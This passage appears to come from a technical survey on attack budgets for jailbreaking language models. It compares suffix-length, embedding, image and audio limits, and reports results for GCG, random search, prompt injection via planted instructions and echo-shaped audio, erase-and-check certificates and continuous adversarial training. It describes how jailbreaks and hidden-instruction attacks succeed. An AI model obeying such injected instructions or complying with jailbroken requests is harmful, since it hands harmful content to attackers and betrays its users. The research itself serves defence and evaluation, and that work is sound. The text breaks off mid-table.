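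Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The 8/255 budget permits about 10^3780 variants of one CIFAR-10 image. A suffix would need to be about 840 tokens long for there to be as many possibilities.

The number of permitted inputs is a poor measure of an attack's strength. A suffix attacker has far fewer inputs to choose from than an attacker altering CIFAR-10 pictures, yet GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna, while the best CIFAR-10 defence keeps about 75% accuracy. The comparison isn't fair, since that image classifier had extensive robustness training and Vicuna had none. But the attacks also differ in what each change can do. An image attacker can move each colour value by only 3% of its range, whereas a suffix attacker can replace a token with any other, and a few tokens can make up a new instruction.

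A token limit also means different things for different models. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 20-token limit allows about 10^102 suffixes. The same string may be 20 tokens for one model and 25 for another. A suffix budget should therefore specify the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, as well as the length.

### What a longer suffix permits and what a search finds

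Raising ε can only help an ideal attacker, because the larger budget includes everything in the smaller one. The same is true of "at most L tokens". If A(L) is the success rate of an attacker who tries every permitted suffix, then

A(L) ≤ A(L + 1) for every L.

Nobody can measure A(L) for 20 tokens, because there are 10^90 possible suffixes and GCG tests at most 256,000 of them, in 500 steps of 512 candidates each. The measured success rate is therefore only a lower bound on A(L), and it need not rise with L.

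Lengthening the suffix sometimes lowers an attack's success rate. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested several suffix lengths on Google's Gemma-7B. They used random search, which changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps any change that helps. With 1,000 steps for each length, success peaked at 25 tokens and was lowest at 60.

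They give two reasons. Longer suffixes were harder to optimise, so on average the search did worse at making the model start with "Sure", despite having more tokens to work with. Very long suffixes also tended to pull the model off topic, so that it agreed and then answered some unrelated request. The 60-token suffixes were the worst at getting a harmful answer, although at least one other length did worse at getting a "Sure".

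In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material the model has been asked to process, such as an email. They optimised one suffix on ten prompts and tested it on 198 others. The suffix worked on all ten training prompts at 20, 25 and 30 tokens, but its success on the new prompts fell steadily as its length increased. They suggest that longer suffixes fit the training prompts too closely.

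LARGO, an attack by Li, Wang and Mao (2025), produces suffixes in ordinary English by searching among the model's embeddings and then having the model put the result into words. Its success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token suffixes, and Li and colleagues think still longer suffixes might do better.

The table adds a simple test by Zou and colleagues, who joined three finished suffixes into one long one.

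| Attack and target | Suffix length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, defended Llama 3, new prompts | 20 / 25 / 30 tokens | 75.3% / 64.1% / 45.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 2 | 50 / 100 / 200 / 300 tokens | 13% / 19.5% / 42% / 65% |
| Zou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | one suffix / three joined | 47.4% / 79.6% |
| Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 | one suffix / three joined | 29.1% / 24.2% |
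| Zou and colleagues, PaLM 2 | one suffix / three joined | 36.1% / 14.4% |

With the joined suffix, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Trying the three suffixes and the joined one in turn worked much better, with success rates of 46.9% on GPT-4 and 66.0% on PaLM 2.

The success rates of different attacks aren't comparable, because the studies used different requests and different tests of success. Li and colleagues, for instance, counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal and included keywords from the request. Under a stricter judge, their success rate at 200 tokens fell from 42% to 28%. The table does show that the effect of length depends on the search and the target, so a longer suffix isn't reliably a stronger attack in practice.

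How a search starts can matter far more than how long it runs. Yang and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 trained with a method called SecAlign to ignore planted instructions. Standard GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts in 500 steps, and on 12% with as many steps as their own attack used. Their attack started from suffixes that had worked on earlier training snapshots of the same model, and it succeeded on 88%. A real attacker wouldn't normally have those snapshots, but Yang and colleagues got 90% on 20 prompts by blending the released weights of the defended and undefended models instead.

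An evaluator who had run only standard GCG would have reported a nearly robust model. In a milder example from Zou and colleagues' results on Llama 2, the suffix optimised for many requests at once worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes optimised for a single request worked on 56%. The requests differed, but an ideal attacker with one request could always have used the shared suffix, so the single-request search probably missed suffixes that would have worked.

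A claim of robustness under a suffix limit needs to state the search method and number of steps as well, because computation also limits the attack.

### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

Limiting suffix length is useful in adversarial training because longer suffixes make training slower. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length M by training on suffixes whose length grows only with the square root of M.

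Their proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot, a transformer with a single linear attention layer. It reads N worked examples of a linear rule, each made up of d numbers and the right answer, and then predicts the answer for a new case. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift each one by up to ε in straight-line distance. If the model trained against M_train such examples and faces M_test of them, its expected squared error is at most

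O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴),

where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. It contains the fourth power of the ratio

√M_test / M_train,

so if an attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the term the same.

For training on 20-token suffixes and an attack with a 120-token suffix, the ratio is √120 / 20 ≈ 0.55. Training on 40 tokens would give the same ratio for a 480-token attack. Training on 5 tokens gives 2.19 for the 120-token attack.

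The experiments matter more than the theorem, because the theorem only gives an upper bound and the actual error may behave differently. The theorem also assumes that the added examples don't greatly outnumber the original ones, but a 120-token suffix is much longer than a typical one-sentence request.

Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using six suffix lengths from 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, drew ten answers to each attacked request, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Training at 20 tokens reduced the success rate by at least 30% for every model, suffix attack and attack length they tried.

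They also give the full figures for GCG against a larger model, Vicuna-13B. The ratio is in brackets.

| Length of the attack | No adversarial training | Trained at 5 tokens | Trained at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 92% | 11% (0.45) | 12% (0.11) |
| 20 tokens | 99% | 30% (0.89) | 11% (0.22) |
| 60 tokens | 98% | 55% (1.55) | 6% (0.39) |
| 120 tokens | 98% | 68% (2.19) | 7% (0.55) |

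For the model trained at 5 tokens, suffix length behaves much like ε, and longer attacks succeed far more often. The model trained at 20 tokens does surprisingly well, resisting suffixes six times as long as any it trained on. Training an image model with a pixel budget of 8/255 gives no comparable protection at 48/255.

A limit on suffix length is only loosely comparable to a limit on pixel changes, because a larger ε lets every pixel value change more, while a longer suffix adds tokens without widening the options for each one.

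The ratio and GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 on each of the five smaller models. For two other attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the relationship held on only some models. Two more attacks succeeded so rarely after training that their success rates had little variation to correlate with the ratio. Any quantity that rises with the attack's length and falls with the training length, such as M_test / M_train, would probably correlate with success too, so these correlations are not evidence for the square root in particular.

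The practical saving is moderate. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours at 20 tokens and 20.4 hours at 50. (Other researchers save more time by attacking the embeddings under an ε limit instead of searching for tokens.)

### Erase-and-check

A length limit also makes a certificate possible, and for suffixes the proof is unusually simple. Kumar and colleagues call their method erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, a separate program that labels a text harmful or safe, and a maximum length d. When a prompt arrives, the method works as follows:

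1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Delete the last two tokens and run it again, and so on up to the last d tokens.
4. Refuse the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions as harmful.

Suppose an attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the deletions removes exactly that suffix and leaves P. If the filter recognises P, the method refuses the prompt, whatever the suffix was. Over any collection of harmful requests, therefore,

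share refused with suffixes of up to d tokens ≥ share that the filter flags with no suffix.

Finding the certified rate only requires running the filter on unattacked harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, a set published by Zou and colleagues. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. That test set is small enough that a true miss rate of about 2% is still plausible, and the training requests also came from AdvBench.

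The deletions are essential. Without them, GCG needed only 12 tokens to bring the DistilBERT filter's detection rate down to zero.

Unlike the certificates for edits and synonyms, this one doesn't weaken as the budget grows. The certified rate is the same for 5 tokens as for 500. The price of a larger d is more computation and more false alarms, and it depends heavily on where the attacker may put the added tokens. For a prompt that arrives with n = 50 tokens and a limit of d = 20, the number of deletions to check is:

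| Where the added tokens may be | Deletions to check | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | d |
| In one block anywhere | 810 | nd |
| In k blocks anywhere | up to a million for k = 2 | (nd)^k |
| Scattered anywhere | about 10^14 | n^d |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, erase-and-check took 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for a single block of up to 30 adversarial tokens. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds with a limit of two to 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six, so a limit of 20 is impractical. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticises erase-and-check for needing exponentially more computation as the limit grows, which is fair for scattered tokens but not for suffixes.

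False alarms arise because every deletion gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. For example, deleting the end of "What would kill my neighbour's lawn?" can leave "What would kill my neighbour", which the filter may flag as harmful. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts to prevent such errors, and it still passed about 98% of safe prompts with a limit of 30 tokens in one block. Llama 2 passed 97% with a 20-token suffix limit, but they tested it on blocks of only up to 12 tokens because accuracy and speed had become much worse.

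Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the deletions, caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes of up to 20 tokens in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. That may be enough for a service where speed matters more than a guarantee.

The certificate covers the filter's decision about a particular request when extra tokens are added. It does not cover changes to the request itself, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work, or requests that the filter misses in their original form. By design, the defense also refuses a harmful request that the user withdraws within the next d tokens, but this is a minor drawback.

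### Attackers who rewrite the request or surround it

The main weakness of a suffix limit is that an attacker doesn't have to keep the request intact and add only a short ending. In Zou and colleagues' study, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. A limit on suffix length doesn't cover rewording, and deleting tokens from the end doesn't undo it.

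Andriushchenko and colleagues report a 25-token suffix, but that count excludes the long handwritten template in which they also place the request. The template alone succeeded on all 50 test requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With templates adapted to each model, and a suffix search where it helped, they reached a 100% success rate on many models from 2023 and 2024, including R2D2, whose developers had trained it specifically against GCG. A template containing an example of the unwanted behaviour was particularly effective against R2D2.

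In principle, erase-and-check could handle a template, since a template only adds text before and after the request. But if the added text can total 300 tokens, there are about 45,000 ways to trim the ends, and a harmless prompt would have to pass the filter after each one. A long context is therefore outside the limit mainly because it would need so many checks. The limit doesn't cover rewritten requests at all.

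Training against suffixes gives some protection against attacks that don't use them, but longer training suffixes don't add much. Fu and colleagues tested their models against PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Without adversarial training, PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests to Vicuna-7B. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced this to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes reduced it only to 55%. The success rate of DeepInception, a fixed role-play attack, did fall to zero, so the protection depends on the attack.

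In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play and invented personas. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. The attack success rate was exactly the same however many tokens the method could delete. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only prompts that contain a removable suffix. The result also follows partly from how Pratap and colleagues define this type of jailbreak, as one that no short deletion would neutralise. Their audit does show that such prompts are easy to find in public, and they didn't have to adapt them to the defence.

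### Certificates for freer changes

Some newer certificates allow changes in more places, but they need extra assumptions or cover only a small radius. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and returns a response consistent with the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice, because the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability.

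Erase-and-check's guarantee covers every adversarial suffix up to its length limit, whereas SmoothLLM's covers only those that random typos would break. Fluent jailbreaks tend to survive typos, and Pratap and colleagues found that SmoothLLM's character changes raised the success rate of such jailbreaks.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids assumptions about the attack. For defences that randomly alter the prompt, it bounds how far any attacker within distance d could lower the average probability of a safe response. This is a knapsack problem, in which the attacker can shift only a limited amount of probability and puts it where it does the most damage. The method certifies that the model is very unlikely to output the word "sure", which is only a proxy for refusing.

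*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate that limits the number of changed tokens, wherever they occur. The defense divides the input into a fixed structural part and a payload that the attacker may change. It then removes random parts of the payload from many copies and combines the results, much as CERT-ED does with deleted words. On Llama 3, this lowered the measured success rate of gradient-based attacks such as GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%, but these rates are not certified.

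The arithmetic of this kind of proof shows why the radius stays small. If each copy keeps k of the payload's n tokens, and the attacker has changed r of them, the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take a payload of 100 tokens and copies that keep ten. With five changed tokens, 58% of copies are clean. Under CERT-ED's voting rule, the safe answer then needs a lead of 83 percentage points. With 20 changed tokens, only 9.5% are clean, and even a unanimous vote proves nothing. To certify 20 changes, each copy could keep at most three tokens out of 100, and the vote would have to be almost unanimous.

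Few requests make sense with three tokens left. Cheng and colleagues retrain the model to handle such sparse text and report that it keeps 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. The attacker in this setting can replace a few words in the middle of the request as well as add a suffix. Rewording the whole request would still change most of its tokens and exceed the radius.

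## Numerical bounds on embeddings, images and sound given to language models

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, whose numbers can change slightly even though the text itself can't. Models that accept images or sound also receive those inputs as numbers. Researchers can therefore set a literal ε for changes to embeddings, images or sound, though what it limits differs from case to case.

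### Training inside a small ball

Adversarial training against GCG is slow because it keeps searching for new suffixes. In the training of R2D2, the model hardened specifically against GCG, each attack took 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search by attacking the embeddings directly. They call the method continuous adversarial training (CAT). For a prompt of n tokens, the permitted inputs are

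E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i,

where E(vᵢ) is the embedding of token i and δᵢ is the change to it. The ℓ2 norm makes this a ball around each token. As with a synonym list, every position may change, but each only slightly. The number of positions stays the same.

They set ε as a share of the average length of the model's token embeddings. It was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B and 0.1 for two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-Mini. (For CAT on those last two, an appendix lists 0.3 instead, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.)

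An attack takes ten gradient steps to make a particular harmful answer more likely. Training then makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely, and mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A variant called CAPO leaves out these conversations and instead uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Each attack takes 20 passes in CAPO and CAT, compared with 2,570 in R2D2. Over all of training, R2D2 used 165.6 million passes, CAPO 552,960 and CAT 234,000. The 299-fold reduction advertised in the paper is for CAPO. By the same counts, CAT's reduction is about 700-fold.

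### The ball probably contains no other token

Someone could submit any image within the 8/255 budget once its pixel values are rounded to whole levels. The embedding budget differs because a user can type only tokens, and the ball around one token's embedding is probably too small to contain another's.

Xhonneux and colleagues scale ε to the length of an embedding rather than to the gaps between tokens, but geometry gives a rough idea of how ε compares with those gaps. Two embeddings of average length are √(2 − 2 cos) lengths apart, the formula Morris and colleagues used for synonyms. Two such embeddings need a cosine similarity of at least 0.99875 to lie within 0.05 lengths of each other, 0.995 to lie within 0.1, and 0.955 to lie within even 0.3. Morris and colleagues' strict synonym filter required only 0.9, although it used a different kind of embedding. *MIXAT* (2025), which builds on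 CAT, also notes that altered embeddings don't generally correspond to any token.

A suffix always falls outside the budget because it adds token positions. So the attacks that CAT allows in training hardly overlap with the attacks that people can type. Small image budgets are usually defended on the grounds that larger budgets include them. That defence doesn't apply here, and only experiments can show whether resistance to attacks inside the ball carries over to text.

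A bound on embeddings serves only the last of the image budget's four purposes, which is to define the set of perturbations used in training. Nobody sees an embedding, so the bound can't be judged by whether a person would notice the change.

### How much protection carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after CAT. AutoDAN is a genetic search over whole prompts, and PAIR rewrites the request.

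| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Protection against GCG is large on every model. Protection against rewriting varies by model, with almost none on Mistral-7B and none on Phi-3-Mini, although CAPO reduced Phi-3-Mini's attack success rate to zero for all three attacks. The training attacks inside the ball contribute to the protection against GCG, since CAPO's training without them lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 points, which is one request.

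They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding attack as a stand-in for GCG because it takes less compute. A correlation that high with a p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, so I would not rely on it to justify replacing a real attack.

The gains came with lower conversation scores and fewer answers to harmless requests. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, Gemma fell from 5.76 to 4.64 and Mistral from 6.74 to 5.81. Phi-3-Mini answered 65% of a set of 40 harmless requests, down from 97.5%, and R2D2 answered 42.5%.

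How to choose ε is not entirely clear. The main text reports that a larger ε made models more robust and less useful, as expected, but the appendix's figures for Gemma show the opposite. The researchers chose ε to balance robustness and usefulness, so its value doesn't indicate what an attacker can do.

### Moving the centre of the ball

*MIXAT* tries to close the gap between the ball and real text by centring the ball on a jailbreak. It first rephrases the harmful request using PAP, a set of fixed persuasion strategies, and then lets the embeddings of the rephrased version move by up to ε:

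x̂ = x′ + δ, where x′ is a rephrasing of x and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

In training, a fixed share of the batches use these rephrasings and the rest use the plain request. One measure in the Zephyr-7B experiments counts a request as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. The last column gives the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | XSTest |
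|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rephrasings only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both, separately | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both, combined (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |

GCG alone succeeds against CAT on 5% of requests, but an attacker who tries several attacks succeeds on 70%. On Llama 3, the success rate for several attacks fell only from 90% to 82.5%. PAP's 0% success rate against MixAT is unsurprising, since MixAT was trained on PAP. MixAT's results against PAIR and GCG are better evidence of robustness, because its training included neither.

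Most of MixAT's advantage over CAT therefore comes from the rephrasings, which have no distance limit. The ε in the formula limits only how far the search may move from an already chosen rephrasing. Summarizing the method as having an "ℓ2 budget of ε" would mislead readers about how far the training inputs are from the original request.

### A theory of why it works

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why changes that nobody can type should protect against text that people can. They extend the simplified setting that Fu and colleagues used for suffix length, a linear transformer that reads N worked examples. They add an embedding matrix, which maps each example to the list of numbers that the model works with, and train the model against changes of up to ε in those numbers. At test time the attacker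 instead alters the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. The expected squared error is then at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε in training lowers the first term, so training on embeddings gives a guarantee about attacks on the input.

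The solution for the trained model suggests how this happens. In it, ε² acts as the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's predictions towards zero. A larger ε makes the model respond less to its whole input, including the attacker's changes. In the limit, the model ignores its examples and always predicts zero, so an attacker can't change its predictions, but it is useless. Its error is hidden in the O(1). This fits the loss of usefulness in the experiments rather well.

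However, the theory does not cover the harder case of replacing one token with another. It assumes continuous inputs, so an input change of length ρ moves the embedding by at most σ_max × ρ, and a small attack on the input is also a small attack on the embedding. Replacing a token makes the embedding jump, probably to a point well outside the ball.

Fu and Wang's experiments don't test the prediction about ε either, because they fix ε at 0.05 for all six models. CAT cut GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B, from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B and from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. But it sometimes made a model's answers much worse. An automated judge preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT and 16% of the time after.

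They propose an extra penalty that evens out the singular values. With it, Vicuna's preference rate was 65%, compared with 37% under CAT, and GCG succeeded only slightly more often, at 16.4%. But on Llama 3.1, the preference rate was 30%, down from 46% under CAT. They also gave the adversarial part of the loss a fifth of the weight it had in their CAT runs, and that alone could explain some of the gains in usefulness.

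### Attackers who hold the weights

A bound ε on changes to embeddings makes little sense as a limit on a real attacker. The people who can alter embeddings freely are mostly those who run the model on their own machines, and they don't have to keep the change small. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, wanted to know a model's worst-case behaviour, so they left the harmful request unchanged, appended embeddings of their own, and optimised those with no limit on size.

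When the researchers optimised a separate attack for each request, the success rate was 100% on every model, apart from 99.4% on Vicuna-7B with a single added embedding. The scoring was generous to the attacker. The researchers counted a request as broken if any answer during the optimisation was harmful, and they counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrases, which can let nonsense through. When they allowed only one answer per request, one of the 100% rates fell to 68.5%. But someone running a model at home can try as often as they like, so the rate that allows many answers is the relevant one.

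Xhonneux and colleagues ran an unlimited embedding attack on their own CAT-trained models and it still broke all of them, although the models resisted attacks within ε better than they had before CAT. A developer who releases a model's weights therefore can't cite robustness at ε = 0.05 as protection against the people who download it. Those people could also remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model, but Schwinn and colleagues found that the embedding attack took less computation and was at least as successful.

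### Counting control in bits

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measures the attacker's power by how many input positions they control, with no limit on distance. Activations are the numbers inside a running model, and Fort mostly attacks them directly after the embedding step. The goal is to make the model output an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. If the attacker controls the activations of a input tokens, the longest sequence that they can force half the time is

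t_max = κ × a.

The multiplier κ was between 24 and 128 for five Pythia models, a family of small open models, so an attacker who controlled one token's activations could dictate dozens of output tokens. When Fort let the attacker replace input tokens instead, the attacker needed about eight to force a single output token.

Most of this difference disappears when Fort counts bits. In the smallest Pythia model, an activation vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes only 15.6 bits.

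| Attack on Pythia-70M | Output tokens controlled per input token | Input bits needed per output bit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Token replacement | 0.12 | 8.3 |

The attack on activations is about 200 times as powerful per token as the attack that replaces tokens, but 2.6 times less efficient per bit. Fort's search picks the replacement tokens one at a time, and a better search might need fewer of them, which would widen the per-bit gap. Fort concludes that forcing attackers to use tokens is itself a strong defence, because it leaves them so few bits to control.

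The experiments concern random output from small models, so they don't predict how often jailbreaks succeed. But bits give a rough way to compare budgets that otherwise share no unit. The 8/255 budget on a CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker about 12,600 bits, and a 20-token suffix for Llama 2 gives about 300. Fort leaves attacks of limited size to future work.

Fort also names two designs that might let outsiders change the activations without having the weights. Some systems insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text, and many models insert images the same way.

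### Pixel and amplitude limits

An attacker can encode far more in a picture than in a suffix, even under a tight limit. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε at 8/255, each value has 17 possible settings, which gives about 615,000 bits in total. With ε at a single brightness level (1/255), each value has three settings, and the total is still about 239,000 bits. Cutting ε to an eighth removes only about three fifths of the bits, because their number grows with the logarithm of ε but in direct proportion to the number of values. These figures count what an attacker could encode, and a particular model may respond to little of it.

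In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that one optimised image could make a model comply with many harmful requests, including kinds not used in the optimisation. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, adapted the method to sound and tested it on SALMONN-7B, a model that takes a recording and a text prompt together. They altered five ordinary recordings, such as music and a child's question about mountains, and paired them with harmful requests that the model otherwise refused. No audio sample could change by more than ε, on a scale where full volume is 1.

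| ε | Peak of the added sound, relative to full volume | Room per second of 16-bit audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 dB | 203,000 bits |
| 0.01 | −40 dB | 150,000 bits |
| 0.001 | −60 dB | 96,000 bits |
| 0.0001 | −80 dB | 45,000 bits |

Gupta and colleagues judged the added sound inaudible at limits of 0.001 and below. Tightening the limit did not generally lower the attack success rate, and the most effective attack used the strictest limit. Attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time, averaged over the recordings and the four limits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that even the strictest limit leaves enough room to encode the signal. The arithmetic in the table's last column supports this, since cutting ε a thousandfold leaves more than a fifth of the bits.

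As with suffix length, the measured rates reflect the search as well as the budget, so the results don't mean that a smaller budget helps the attacker. The rates are also fairly low, and unoptimised random noise succeeded 8% of the time. SALMONN relies on Vicuna for its language ability and safety training, and many simpler attacks succeed against Vicuna. A better-defended model might require a larger change, and ε would then affect the success rate.

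Two other restrictions made little difference either. Attacks confined to certain frequencies averaged 14%, and attacks that put a short burst of sound before an untouched recording averaged 15.4%. Playing the altered files through a loudspeaker and recording them on a phone weakened the attacks more than any other form of degradation tested.

### Who must not notice

Whether these limits matter in practice depends on who the attacker is. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot can upload any picture or recording, and has no reason to disguise it because usually nobody else will see or hear it. Evidence that a model resists changes of up to 0.001 doesn't show that it is safe from this attacker, who can make changes of 0.1 or upload a file full of noise.

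Other attackers tamper with somebody else's recording. A user might ask an assistant to summarise a meeting or identify a piece of music from a file that contains a hidden instruction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that this attacker controls only the recording, doesn't know what the user will ask, and works in the user's presence. The attack may fail if the user hears something odd, so the attacker has a reason to stay close to the unaltered recording, which provides a real reference input.

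Gupta and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a malicious user speaks to a bank's system at a public booth. The user is the attacker but has to avoid alarming bystanders. It is therefore more useful to ask whether anyone who might intervene is listening than to ask who the user is, although the user's identity can suggest the answer.

A third party's attack can satisfy a loudness limit and still be obvious to the victim. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who play a sound just after the victim has finished speaking. If that sound is a recording of somebody asking for something harmful, a tiny ε around it doesn't conceal the attack, because the victim hears the request itself. They therefore tried to hide the intent, for example by starting from music or harmless speech. For the limit to be useful, it has to be measured from a sound that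 the victim would accept.

A change can also exceed a loudness limit and still sound natural. Chen, Wang and colleagues shape their changes to resemble the echo of a room instead of adding noise. Echo delays parts of the sound, which lowers SNR sharply. For example, delaying a steady 500 Hz tone by one millisecond inverts its waveform, and this inaudible change gets the same SNR as noise with four times the power of the original. An SNR threshold would therefore reject a harmless echo but could accept a faint, audible hiss.

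Their method therefore penalises distance from the recording as it would sound in a real room, not from the recording itself. They report SNR alongside separate measures of spectral difference and, for speech, of intelligibility and perceived quality. Anyone setting a budget for this kind of attack should do the same, and should also ask listeners who know where the recording was made whether the echo fits the room, since a strong echo would be out of place in a meeting recorded in a small carpeted office.

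## Deciding whether a jailbreak can have a distance limit at all

When an attacker hides an instruction in someone else's recording, an evaluator can measure the change from the original. But someone who types a harmful request into a chatbot hasn't altered anything, and Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks therefore have no meaningful distance limit. They first made this argument in a 2025 workshop paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and revised it for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The new title is much blunter, but in the abstract they still warn only that another decade of work may be failing to produce meaningful progress.

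### A rule about one picture and a rule about every prompt

If an attacker repaints a cat as a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has made no error. Image researchers limit the distance from the original to rule out such changes. A jailbreak instead breaks a rule that applies whatever the user types, such as never giving out instructions for building explosives.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
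|---|---|---|
| Condition | For every x′ near x, keep x's label: f(x′) = y | For every prompt p, never produce prohibited output: M(p) ∉ H |
| What someone must specify | A reference input x, its label y, a distance and ε | The set H of prohibited outputs |
| What breaks it | One wrong answer inside the budget | One prohibited answer to any prompt at all |

Rando and colleagues call the image constraint input-dependent and the jailbreak constraint input-independent. The jailbreak label isn't quite exact, because the answer "yes" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) allow for this by giving each question its own set of prohibited answers, and call a model secure only if it never gives a prohibited answer to any question. An evaluator may therefore have to read the prompt to judge the answer, but the condition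 includes no second prompt from which to measure the first prompt's distance.

Some definitions of a jailbreak do include an original prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse. A judge then checks whether the model's answer fulfils the intent of the original prompt. The transformation can be anything, so the original prompt sets the attacker's goal but doesn't limit how far the attacker can depart from it. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence, defines a jailbreak as any user prompt that elicits harmful content, with no reference to an original.

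Attacks on image classifiers can also be defined without a reference input. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, with no limit ε on its distance from an original image. A defence lost if it confidently gave the wrong answer even once, and won the main prize if it went 90 days without doing so.

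Without ε, nobody could copy a label from a nearby picture, so human judges had to look at each attack and agree unanimously on what it showed, and the organisers planned to limit attackers to ten submissions a day. They also chose a task with only two classes and threw out ambiguous pictures. They let defences decline to answer, but required each one to classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly so that it couldn't decline everything. Most image researchers kept the distance limit, which took far less work.

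### Six kinds of attack

A distance limit needs a reference input, and distance from that input should be related to danger. Some jailbreaks have a reference input and others don't, but for almost all of them, distance is poorly related to danger.

| Attack | Is there a reference input? | Does distance from it track danger? |
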